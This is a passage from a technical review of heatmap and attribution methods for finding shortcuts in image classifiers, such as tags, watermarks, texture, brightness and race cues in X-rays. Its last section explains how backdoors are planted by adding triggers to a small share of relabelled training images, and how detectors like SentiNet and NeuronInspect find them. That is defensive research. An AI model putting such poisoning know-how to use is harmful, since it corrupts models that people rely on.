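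SHAP's apparent lead is harder to interpret because each experiment used a different version. Adebayo and colleagues used KernelSHAP, Sun and colleagues used a patch-based version, Kim and colleagues used DeepSHAP, and Zhou and colleagues used GradientSHAP, which is essentially expected gradients and so closely related to integrated gradients. Adebayo and colleagues tested expected gradients separately, and it scored 0.85 on their relaxed benchmark, compared with 0.78 for KernelSHAP. A developer who chose SHAP because of these results would still have to decide which version to use.

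All the trained networks in these four experiments were convolutional, so the rankings might not hold for other designs. The 2025 experiments with watermarked zebras and with patients' sex, described earlier, combined the scores of many images instead of judging one heatmap at a time. Their results changed with the strength of the spurious correlation in the training data, a change that Zhou and colleagues had rarely seen in individual heatmaps.

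Since the best method depends on the artifact, Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers test their chosen method before using it to analyse the real model. They would plant a known artifact in their own data, train a model that has to rely on it, and check whether the method marks it. This could reveal, for instance, that a method misses thin lines in a hospital's X-rays. The test only covers artifacts that the developers think of planting.

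## Experiments with unsuspected artifacts and false alarms

In the experiments with planted image artifacts, the researchers knew which artifact to look for and usually had images that contained it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may have neither advantage. For example, the model may rely on a hospital tag that appears in none of the auditor's X-rays, and the auditor may have no reason to think of tags. Adebayo and colleagues designed their 2022 experiments to test this harder case.

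### Tags, stripes and blur

They used three tasks: assigning children's hand X-rays to one of five bone-age categories, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and recognising ten breeds of dog. In each task, they planted an artifact in the training images of one class: a tag with the letters "MGH", vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared in the "pre-puberty" images.

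A model's spurious score is the share of its predictions for other classes that switch to the artifact's class when the researchers add the artifact. They called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class. They left out models between these thresholds, so their results don't cover models that use an artifact only some of the time.

They then compared pairs of heatmaps by structural similarity, the same measure as in their 2020 experiment.

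| Measure | Heatmaps compared | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | spurious model's heatmap of a tagged image, and an ideal heatmap that marks only the tag | the method marks the tag when it should |
| Cause for concern | spurious and normal models' heatmaps of the same untagged image | the spurious model looks normal |
| False alarm | spurious and normal models' heatmaps of the same tagged image | the normal model looks spurious |
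| False alarm against the ideal | normal model's heatmap of a tagged image, and the ideal heatmap | the method marks the tag when it shouldn't |

A good method should score high on known-signal detection and low on everything else. The name "cause for concern" is easy to misread, because a high score means a reviewer would see little cause for concern. A weakness of the false alarm measure is that two heatmaps can resemble each other because neither marks the tag, so the comparison with the ideal heatmap is useful.

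These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays, averaged over five models of each kind:

| Method | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | False alarm against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

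Adebayo and colleagues treat scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By this standard, all four methods marked the known tag reasonably well. The results for stripes were similar.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, but three of the four scores are between 0.35 and 0.39, so the two models' heatmaps of the same untagged X-ray looked quite different. This difference would be of little use to a reviewer who has only one of the models. It may also have little to do with the tag, because two normal models trained from different random initial weights might differ as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison.

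All four methods did badly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. Known-signal detection scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 across the three tasks. Another table in the appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, so the exact figures for blur are uncertain.

### Heatmaps of models that ignore the tag

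The false alarms are the more worrying result. For each method and task, the table below gives two scores for how closely the heatmap of a tagged image matches the ideal heatmap. The first score is for models that rely on the tag, and the second is for models that ignore it.

| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 and 0.56 | 0.51 and 0.42 | 0.71 and 0.76 |
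| SmoothGrad | 0.66 and 0.53 | 0.49 and 0.48 | 0.76 and 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 and 0.46 | 0.47 and 0.41 | 0.79 and 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 and 0.61 | 0.76 and 0.63 | 0.88 and 0.81 |

In the dog photos, the two numbers in each pair are nearly the same. The second would be much lower if the methods tracked what the models rely on. For the gradient method, the models that ignored the tag came closer to the ideal. A reviewer who saw a bright tag on one of these heatmaps would learn almost nothing about whether the model used it.

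Guided backpropagation had both the highest detection scores and the highest false alarm scores. Its heatmaps had barely changed when higher layers were reset in the earlier test, which suggests that they mostly reflect the image, including sharp edges such as those of printed letters. This is probably why the method marks the tag almost as clearly for a model that doesn't rely on it as for one that does. In the dog photos, its heatmaps for normal models matched the ideal better (0.81) than any other method's heatmaps for spurious models.

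The gap between the two numbers was nevertheless wider for guided backpropagation than for most of the other methods, so someone comparing a spurious model with a normal one might be able to tell them apart. But an auditor with a single heatmap can't make that comparison, and would have to know how bright a tag normally appears when the model ignores it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two alternatives to attributions, and both required the reviewer to suspect the right artifact.

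- TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, though not the blur, and it raised no false alarm about the tag. But when they tested only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. A related technique looks for concepts automatically by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples.
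- Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. For a tagged test image, the spurious model's ranking contained more tagged training images. The reviewer would still have to choose a tagged test image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

Later in 2022, Shea Cardozo and colleagues replied with *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the three measures are hard to interpret and have different units for different kinds of explanation. To demonstrate this, they invented ideal and random heatmaps for a simple task, telling hearts from ovals, in which a spurious model relies on a stripe. The ideal heatmaps mark the stripe, or the place where it would be, when the spurious model uses it, and otherwise mark the shape. The random heatmaps are noise.

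| Invented heatmaps | Known-signal detection | Cause for concern | False alarm | EDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.823 |
| Ideal with added noise | 0.970 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.702 |
| Random | 0.965 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.512 |

Random heatmaps should fail every test, but they scored 0.965 on known-signal detection. The ideal heatmaps scored 0.990 on false alarms even though they mark different things for the two models. These failures are serious, but they may not fully apply to the X-ray experiment, because Adebayo and colleagues measured a similarity of less than 0.00023 between two random images. Structural similarity contains small constants that make faint pictures look alike, so how researchers scale the heatmaps could explain the difference. The safest conclusion is that a similarity score means little without the score of random heatmaps for comparison.

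The alternative that Cardozo and colleagues propose replaces the reviewer with a second model, here called the detector:

1. Train 100 models that rely on an artifact and 100 that don't.
2. Compute explanations for the predictions of 70 models from each group.
3. Train the detector to tell from a single explanation which group its model belongs to.
4. Test the detector on new images and the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy is the EDS.

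An EDS of 0.5 is no better than guessing, whether the explanation is a heatmap, a list of training images or a set of concepts. The measure comes from information theory. If both groups are equally common, the detector's average error (its cross-entropy, in bits) is

error = 1 − D_JS + D_KL.

D_JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two groups of explanations are. It is 0 if they are indistinguishable and 1 if they never overlap. D_KL is the extra error a detector makes compared with the best possible one. For a near-perfect detector, D_KL is close to 0, so D_JS can be estimated from the error. Real detectors were seldom that good, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

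Even ideal heatmaps can't reach an EDS of 1. When an image shows an oval without a stripe, the ideal heatmaps for both models mark the oval, so the detector can only guess. If such images make up a quarter of the total, the highest possible score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

Cardozo and colleagues then tested integrated gradients on real networks that classified simple shapes. The artifacts were a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise over the whole image. The last column for each dataset covers the hardest images, which lack the artifact and belong to a class that never had it in training.

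| Artifact | Flat shapes: all images | Flat shapes: hardest images | 3D shapes: all images | 3D shapes: hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In the 3D experiments, the detector could nearly always recognise a spurious model from one heatmap of an image unrelated to the artifact. Rankings of influential training images (scores from 0.68 to 0.89) and extracted concepts (0.57 to 0.74) also beat chance. Heatmaps can therefore contain information about a shortcut even when the image doesn't.

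### Could a person use the difference?

Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that the 3D heatmaps show no obvious sign that a person could use. In a 200-person study by Adebayo and colleagues, participants who were not warned about the artifact did not conclusively reject spurious models, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

The detector also has training data that an auditor lacks: labelled heatmaps from 140 models, half of which rely on the same artifact as the spurious models in the test. A developer would have to know the artifact and plant it to build such a detector, so the signal is "unknown" only in the sense that the test image may not contain it. A fairer test of discovery would train the detector on models that rely on squares and check whether it recognises models that rely on stripes.

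Even an accurate detector shows only that a model resembles the spurious group, without identifying the cause, such as a square in the corner. It could be relying on a faint texture that appears in a network's heatmaps whenever the training images contained squares. That texture would be enough to trigger an automatic alarm, but a developer would still have to find the shortcut before repairing it.

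An EDS above 0.5 is therefore evidence that the information exists, which is a much weaker claim than saying a person can detect the shortcut. The phrase "may be effective" in the paper's subtitle is optimistic if "effective" means that a reviewer would notice the problem. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since one tests whether a viewer would see a difference and the other tests whether any pattern in the heatmaps could reveal it.

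### Looking for the artifact in the training images

Another option is to explain the training images instead of the test image. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to tell sheep from cows after adding a red square to the bottom right corner of the sheep photos. The test photos had no squares, and the network often mistook sheep for cows.

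Grad-CAM's heatmap of one such sheep mostly marked the sheep. The network's problem was the missing square, which Grad-CAM couldn't mark because it wasn't in the image. A heatmap couldn't mark the missing horse tag for the same reason.

Training feature attribution works in two steps. It first gives each training image a score for its influence on the test prediction,

S = cos(g_test, g_train),

where each g lists how the network's error on that image would change with each of its weights. If S is positive, a small training step that reduces the error on the training image also reduces it on the test image. If S is negative, the step makes the test prediction worse. The method then computes how fast S would change if each pixel of the training image changed, and draws the result as a heatmap of that training image.

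For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heatmap of the top-ranked image highlighted the square. The ranking alone would have been weak evidence, since the sheep in the training set had squares anyway. The heatmap showed that the square mattered more than the animal.

Bacha and George also checked whether the highlighted pixels influence training. They kept only the top 20% of an image's pixels, took one more training step on it, and measured the error on the test image. The error fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20%. They then varied the share of dog photos in a training set that contained an added patch, from 0 to 100%. As the share increased, more of the top-ranked pixels in the influential training images fell inside the patch. But the test images were ships with the patch pasted onto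 them, so the experiment differs from the case of the sheep without a square.

The sheep example was also easier than a real audit. A developer who scrolled through the training photos would soon notice the red square on the sheep without an attribution. The search also started from a mistake, and mistakes were common only because the test photos lacked the square. If the test set came from the same source as the training set, its sheep would have squares too, and the network would classify them correctly. The method looks most promising for a developer who has an unexplained error and too many training images to inspect. For text classifiers, *UNMASK* (2026) also starts by finding artifacts in the training data, then tests whether the model relies on them.

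### The watermark example revisited

The false alarms that Adebayo and colleagues reported raise a question about the best-known case reports. Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that LRP heatmaps of horse photos highlighted a source tag, and took this as a sign that the model relied on it. In the preprint *Feature salience* (February 2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues ask whether a heatmap would highlight a watermark even if the model didn't rely on it.

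They trained networks to tell cats from dogs using three versions of the same 9,600 photos. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half the dogs and half the cats had it, so it didn't help tell them apart. The third version had no watermarks. For each version they trained 25 networks, using five random divisions of the data and five sets of starting weights.

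| Training photos | AUC on confounded test photos | AUC on balanced test photos | AUC without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks' AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped being informative, which shows that they had used it. The balanced networks had no such drop.

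Clark and colleagues then made two copies of every test photo, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps with integrated gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP and deconvolution (the DeConvNet method). They measured

RIW = (average size of the scores on the watermark's pixels) / (average size of the scores on all pixels).

An RIW of 1 means the watermark's pixels score no higher than average. The watermark covered 1,983 of the 16,384 pixels, or 12%, so an RIW of 2 means it received about 24% of the attribution.

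The researchers compared several explanations for a bright watermark. If attributions track what a network has learned about the classes, RIW should be much higher for the confounded networks. If they respond to unfamiliar objects, RIW should be high only for the networks trained without watermarks. If they mainly respond to whatever stands out in the photo, RIW should be high for all the networks on watermarked photos.

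The results fit the last explanation best. RIW was around 2 for photos with the watermark and around 1 for photos without it, whichever version the network was trained on. Whether the photo had a watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in RIW, depending on the method, while whether the training was confounded or balanced explained only 2% to 3%. All five methods gave the watermark slightly more attribution in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones, but the difference was far too small to help someone looking at a heatmap. The watermark got the most attribution in networks trained without any watermarks, so unfamiliarity probably plays some part.

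As a control, Clark and colleagues processed the same photos without a network. An edge-detection filter, and even the photo's brightness, gave the watermark a similarly raised RIW.

### Brightness and the baseline

A further control reversed the colour code, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. This doesn't change what a photo shows, and the networks classified about as well as before. But the watermark now lowered the RIW instead of raising it for GradientSHAP, one variant of LRP and, in the confounded and balanced networks, integrated gradients. Deconvolution and the other variant of LRP still marked the watermark, which suggests they respond more to edges than to brightness.

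Part of the problem may come from the default baseline of integrated gradients. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, and a bright one can easily score high. Reversing the code turns the baseline white, which puts the bright watermark close to it. A reviewer could choose a different baseline.

Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they altered the brightness of whole photos of animals and vehicles. Most methods gave more attribution to lightness in brighter photos, whether or not brightness had helped to predict the class in training. The exception was deconvolution, which correctly responded to the changes only in the networks for which brightness had been informative.

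### How far the criticism reaches

Some of the attribution to the watermark may be correct even in the balanced networks. A translucent watermark changes the appearance of the fur beneath it, and a network may need to detect the watermark to correct for it. Clark and colleagues use the term suppressor for a feature like this, which helps the network but carries no information about the class. The networks that had never seen watermarks did slightly worse on photos that had them, so the watermark must have affected some of their outputs. Either kind of heatmap would mislead a reviewer looking for shortcuts, but comparing each network's output on the two copies of a photo would show how often the heatmap was wrong about the network and how often it correctly highlighted a harmless watermark.

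The 2% to 3% figure comes from photos with and without the watermark combined, and the watermark's presence accounts for most of the variation in that mixture. Among watermarked photos alone, the type of training would probably explain a larger share, although the distributions for confounded and balanced networks still looked much alike. RIW also ignores whether a score is positive or negative, so it could miss the difference between a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" and one that isn't evidence for any class. All the networks had the same fairly small convolutional design, and all the methods ran with default settings.

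Despite these limits, a highlighted watermark should not be treated as proof of a shortcut, because Adebayo and colleagues had found the same kind of false alarm with different images, networks and measures. The practice is still common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), which appeared two months after the preprint, describes the scores of LRP and similar methods as indicating how strongly each feature contributed to the decision.

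The finding about the horse tag still holds, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting the tag out and pasting it onto another photo. The tag was also just as visible in the photos they gave to the neural network, yet that network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The two models had very different designs, so comparing them can't rule out an effect of brightness or edges, but it would be surprising if the other model's heatmaps had highlighted the tag only because it stood out.

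## Shortcuts with no fixed place in the image

A tag, a watermark or a metal token occupies one part of an image, so a heatmap can mark it. Blur, noise and overall brightness affect the whole image. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists image quality among the irrelevant cues that medical models have used. An object's texture and colour occupy the same pixels as the features that the model should use. When a model relies on any of these properties, a heatmap can show which pixels it uses but not which property of those pixels matters.

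### A classifier that uses brightness

Suppose that the sicker patients in a dataset come from a hospital whose scanner produces brighter X-rays. A model could then predict disease from the mean brightness alone:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d) / d,

where d is the number of pixels and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The gradient is 1/d at every pixel. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, that is 1/50,176, or about 0.00002. The heatmap is therefore a flat rectangle that looks the same for every patient. SmoothGrad produces the same rectangle, because it averages identical maps.

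Some methods multiply the gradient by the input, which gives pixel i a score of xᵢ/d. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the same result here. An image with only four pixels shows the effect:

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.200 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.025 |

The last column is the original image at a quarter of its brightness. Its scores add up to 0.5, the model's output, so the attribution is correct by its own definition. But on a chest X-ray, the bones and heart appear white, so they would get the highest scores, and a reviewer could easily conclude that the model relied on the heart.

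An intervention check would correct this impression by showing that the cue has a large total effect but almost none at any single pixel. Adding 0.1 to every pixel raises the score by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to one pixel raises it by only 0.000002.

Noise can produce an even more misleading heatmap. Suppose a model measures graininess by averaging the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of six pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the gradient is −0.24 at the third pixel, +0.24 at the fourth and zero elsewhere, so it marks the edge between the dark and light halves. In a photo of a cat, this model's heatmap would include the cat's outline, which could wrongly suggest that the model recognises cats by their shape.

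### Shape, texture or colour

Even when a model does use the cat that a heatmap highlights, the heatmap doesn't show whether the model used the animal's shape, the texture of its fur or its colour. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, separated shape from texture with style transfer, which redraws one picture with the texture of another. They made images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original photo "tabby cat" with 71% confidence and the edited one "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence.

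The full test had 1,280 images in 16 categories. The researchers made them only from photos and textures that all four networks in the test could classify correctly. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and chose a category. The percentages below cover only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture:

| | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
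| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

A substantial share of answers matched neither, because some of the edited images were hard for people and networks alike.

Colour seems to have mattered less. Networks and people recognised objects in greyscale photos about as well as in the colour originals. The test used only 160 photos of objects on white backgrounds, so it doesn't rule out colour shortcuts in other datasets.

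The preference for texture came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. They also tested a network modified to use only patches of 9 × 9 pixels. Its top five guesses included the correct class for 70% of ordinary ImageNet photos but only 10% of repainted ones. Small patches of texture were therefore enough to do fairly well on the original benchmark.

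The four networks date from 2012 to 2015, so these percentages describe old models. ResNet-50 went from 22% to 81% when trained on different images, so a developer can't assume either bias in a newer model and would have to repeat the test. A heatmap wouldn't show which bias the model has, because either version of ResNet-50 could produce a bright patch over the cat.

Whether texture is a shortcut depends on the task. Elephants have distinctive skin, so a model that recognizes them by its texture is using a real feature, though it may fail on a blurry photo or a drawing.

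### Noise and the early layers

Adebayo and colleagues (2022) tested attribution methods that did badly on planted blur, and Zhou and colleagues tested methods that were inconsistent on planted dimming and colour shifts. Yet networks learn such cues easily. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) compared noise (a random value between 0 and 0.15 at each pixel) with small squares, at either a fixed position or random ones, in chest X-rays.

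The networks had to detect pneumothorax. In training, the artifact was associated with the diagnosis to varying degrees, which the researchers call its prevalence. In the test images, it was equally common in both classes. The table shows the gap in the share of pneumothorax cases detected between images where the artifact followed the training pattern and images where it did not.

| Prevalence in training | Noise | Square, fixed position | Square, random position |
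|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.131 | 0.020 | 0.015 |
| 75% | 0.445 | 0.387 | 0.201 |
| 95% | 0.939 | 0.912 | 0.791 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

A gap of 1 means that the network detected every case that fitted the pattern and none of the others. The noise affected the networks at least as much as the squares did, although a small part of its effect didn't come from a shortcut. Even the network trained on clean images had a gap of 0.131, probably because noise hides some of the fine texture in the lungs.

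Boland and colleagues then looked for the layers where each shortcut appears. They attached a probe to each of several layers in a trained network. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts the diagnosis from a layer's output. They measured each probe's confidence by how far its prediction was from 0.5, and compared a network trained on clean images with networks trained on images where the artifact perfectly matched the diagnosis.

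With noise as the shortcut, the probes' confidence was far higher than in the clean network from the earliest layers, whereas with squares most of the excess appeared only in later layers. Boland and colleagues explain that noise is a low-level feature that the network can detect with very little processing. They saw similar patterns in other datasets and network designs.

The probes may exaggerate this difference. Each one averages the layer's output over the whole image before predicting the diagnosis, which preserves a signal that is present everywhere but dilutes a small square. An auditor would also need a clean network for comparison, since high confidence in an early layer could mean that the task is easy. Still, the result is a reason to use other methods besides Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer and so can't show where in the network a signal first becomes available.

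### Race in medical images

In one well-known case, networks recognised patients' race from medical images, but researchers never found the cue. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict self-reported race, which they define as a social, not a biological, category. Radiologists widely believe that identifying race from such images is almost impossible. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the networks' AUCs ranged from 0.91 to 0.98. Their AUCs were 0.87 and 0.90 on CT scans from two other sources, and 0.81 on mammograms.

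The heatmaps didn't help explain this. In the preprint *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) drew Grad-CAM maps for random cases and asked five radiologists to examine them. The radiologists found no part of the body that consistently stood out. The journal version calls the maps "non-contributory".

The researchers next checked whether known differences between patient groups could explain the result. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the recorded diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. However, after training on data with the same distribution of diseases for each race, the AUC was only 0.75. Differences in disease may therefore have contributed more than the other tests suggest, although the smaller training set could explain part of the drop if balancing the diseases meant discarding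 many images.

They also altered the chest X-rays themselves. In some tests they trained new networks on the altered images, and in others they showed altered images to a network trained on unaltered ones. Unaltered images gave AUCs of about 0.93 to 0.98, depending on the network.

| Alteration | New network? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cap the brightest pixels, to hide bone density | yes | about 0.95 to 0.96 |
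| Blank out one ninth of the image | yes | 0.90 to 0.91 |
| Keep only one ninth of the image | yes | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Shrink the image to 4 × 4 pixels | yes | 0.63 to 0.66 |
| Remove the lungs | no | 0.85 to 0.87 |
| Keep only the lungs | no | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Add noise | no | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blur the image | no | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Cover the area that the heatmap marked | no | at least 0.67 |

The figures for ninths, lungs and 4 × 4 images come from the preprint. Its figures for other tests are inconsistent. For the test that covers the marked area, for example, the text gives AUCs above 0.86, but a table gives 0.79 to 0.88. All of these AUCs are well above chance, so the inconsistency affects the size of the drop more than the conclusion.

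Training a new network on one ninth of the image shows that this ninth contains information about race, but not that the original network used it. Covering the marked area tests the original network more directly. The AUC fell when the area was covered, so the area probably mattered, but the network could still predict race from the rest of the image. Some of the drop may also come from the unfamiliar rectangle used to cover it.

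The researchers also filtered the X-rays to separate slow changes in brightness, such as the broad outline of the chest, from rapid ones, such as fine texture, and trained new networks on one or the other. With only the slow changes, performance didn't fall sharply until the images were badly degraded. With only the rapid changes, it remained high even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Both broad and fine patterns therefore carry information about race. A heatmap combines these patterns at each pixel, so even a correct one couldn't separate them.

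A diagnostic model could use this information as a shortcut if race and diagnosis are correlated in its training data. In the preprint, Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained a new final layer to predict race. The AUCs were 0.80 to 0.86, so the network had encoded race without being trained to. But this doesn't show that its diagnoses depended on race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that models appear to use race to produce different outcomes, but they take the differences in performance from earlier studies and did not test this link themselves.

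Race may also be harder to recognise in other kinds of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined echocardiograms (ultrasound videos of the heart). Its models predicted age and sex accurately at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and generalised poorly. The experiments suggest that the models inferred race from other characteristics that differ between the patient groups.

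### Comparing region rankings with OSCAR

Achara and colleagues show that encoding an attribute can be a poor sign that a network relies on it. They trained one network to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on X-rays where almost all patients with effusion were female, and another on balanced data. A probe predicted the patient's sex from the first network with an AUC of 0.924 and from the second with an AUC of 0.909. Yet the biased network was right for only about 26% of patients in the group where it did worst, while the balanced one did much better.

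Their method, OSCAR, instead checks whether the tested model ranks the regions of an image much as an attribute predictor does, after controlling for the balanced model's ranking. For photos and X-rays, the researchers defined the regions with a grid or with patches that follow the image's edges. For brain scans, they used an anatomical atlas with 95 regions.

To control for the balanced model, they use its ranking to predict each of the other two rankings with a straight-line fit, then correlate the errors of the two predictions. They also map how much each region contributes to this partial correlation.

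If T is the tested model, A the attribute model and B the balanced model, the partial correlation is

ρ = (r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)),

where each r is the ordinary correlation between two rankings. Suppose that T and A each have a correlation of 0.5 with B. If their correlation with each other is 0.25, ρ is 0, because the balanced model accounts for all of their agreement. If it is 0.8, ρ is 0.55 / 0.75, or about 0.73.

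The balanced model should also reduce false alarms. If an attribution method marks bright areas regardless of what the model has learned, this will affect all three rankings, and the partial correlation will remove much of the effect.

Achara and colleagues deliberately gave the tested models very biased training data:

| Dataset | Link in the training data | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA (face photos) | 4,975 of 5,000 blond people were women, and 4,975 of 5,000 others were men | 0.85 to 0.97 |
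| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 4,975 of 5,000 X-rays with effusion were of women, and 4,975 of 5,000 others were of men | 0.76 to 0.92 |
| ADNI (brain scans) | 459 of 467 scans with Alzheimer's disease were of men, and 859 of 880 others were of women | 0.89 |

The researchers then gradually added examples that broke the pattern, up to 40% of the training data, and the partial correlation fell as they did. This drop is better evidence than the high correlations alone, since it shows that the measure responds to the strength of the link. The partial correlation also stayed fairly stable when they retrained the networks from different random starting points.

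On CelebA, the partial correlation fell below zero, while on CheXpert it moved towards zero. Achara and colleagues interpret the negative values as a sign of local cues, such as features of the lower face, and the gradual decline as a sign of diffuse ones, such as the shadow of breast tissue, though they acknowledge that this isn't certain. With a second network design, the CheXpert value also became slightly negative, and its map suggested more local cues.

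A region's contribution is the product of its standardised errors in the two straight-line fits. This product is positive if both models rank the region higher than the balanced model would predict or if both rank it lower, so a bright region on the map may be one to which both models give little weight. The map also doesn't show whether a model uses the region's shape, texture or brightness. Editing the images, for instance with a generative network, could help distinguish these.

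The p-values may be too optimistic. To calculate them, Achara and colleagues shuffle the regions 10,000 times and check how often a correlation that strong appears by chance. But neighbouring regions of a heatmap usually have similar scores, and shuffling separates these similar scores, which can make a chance resemblance between two rankings look significant.

OSCAR works only if the images are aligned, so that the same region shows roughly the same part of the body in every patient. The auditor also has to name the attribute in advance and have labels for it. With those labels, the auditor could more simply compare the model's accuracy across groups on a balanced test set, which would have exposed the biased effusion network without heatmaps. OSCAR mainly adds suggestions about which regions to investigate.

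## Tests with backdoored image classifiers

Someone who controls a model's training can deliberately plant a shortcut, called a backdoor. The model then behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might recognise ordinary stop signs but classify a stop sign with a sticky note on it as a speed limit sign.

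To plant a backdoor, the attacker usually adds the trigger to some training images and changes their labels to the target class. Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2019), in *Februus*, found that altering 1% of the training images was enough for the trigger to work every time.

Backdoors are a strict test of attribution methods because testers know exactly which pixels belong to the trigger. They can confirm that the model uses the trigger by adding it to clean images. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal the backdoor because clean images don't contain the trigger.

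Security researchers use attributions to find backdoors that an attacker may have planted. Other researchers plant backdoors themselves to measure how well attributions work.

### SentiNet: flagging a triggered image

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, try to catch a triggered image when it reaches the model. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and keep the area that scores above 15% of the maximum.
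2. Subtract the heatmaps of other classes that the model finds in parts of the image. In a face photo, this can remove the face and leave the trigger.
3. Paste the remaining region onto 100 clean images and count how many switch to the predicted class.
4. Fill the region with noise, paste it again and record the model's confidence. Low confidence suggests that the region changes answers merely by covering objects.
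5. Flag the image if these two results are unusual compared with those of clean images.

The heatmap only supplies a candidate region. Whether an alarm is raised depends on an intervention check, which pastes that region into other images and tests whether the classifier's answer changes. A heatmap that marks a harmless object therefore rarely causes a false alarm, because a small harmless object seldom changes the answer for many other images.

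On a face recognition model with a backdoor, SentiNet flagged 365 of 368 successful attacks (99.2%) and about 0.3% of clean images. It did worse on a road-sign detector whose trigger was a yellow flower, flagging 114 of 134 successful attacks (85%) and 19 of 145 clean signs (13%). Chou and colleagues attribute this to the detector's coarser heatmaps. If one sign in 1,000 had a trigger, SentiNet would flag about 131 clean signs and at most one real attack. The paper's average detection rate of 96% also includes patches that fool models without a backdoor.

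SentiNet can find a trigger anywhere in an image, but only if the trigger is small, is in one piece and works on any image. It does not cover triggers that change the whole image.

### NeuronInspect: flagging a model from clean images

A buyer checking a model before using it will probably have only clean images, which don't contain the trigger. *NeuronInspect* (Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava, 2019) computes gradient heatmaps of clean images for every class, not just the predicted one. The gradient shows where a change would raise a class's score, so the heatmap for the target class may be bright where the trigger would go.

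They summarise the heatmaps of each class with three numbers:

- Sparseness is the sum of the absolute scores, which is low if only a small area is bright.
- Smoothness measures how abruptly the scores change between neighbouring pixels, and is low for a compact patch.
- Persistence compares the bright areas of heatmaps from different images. For two images, it counts the pixels that are bright in only one of the heatmaps, so it is low if the same area is bright in both.

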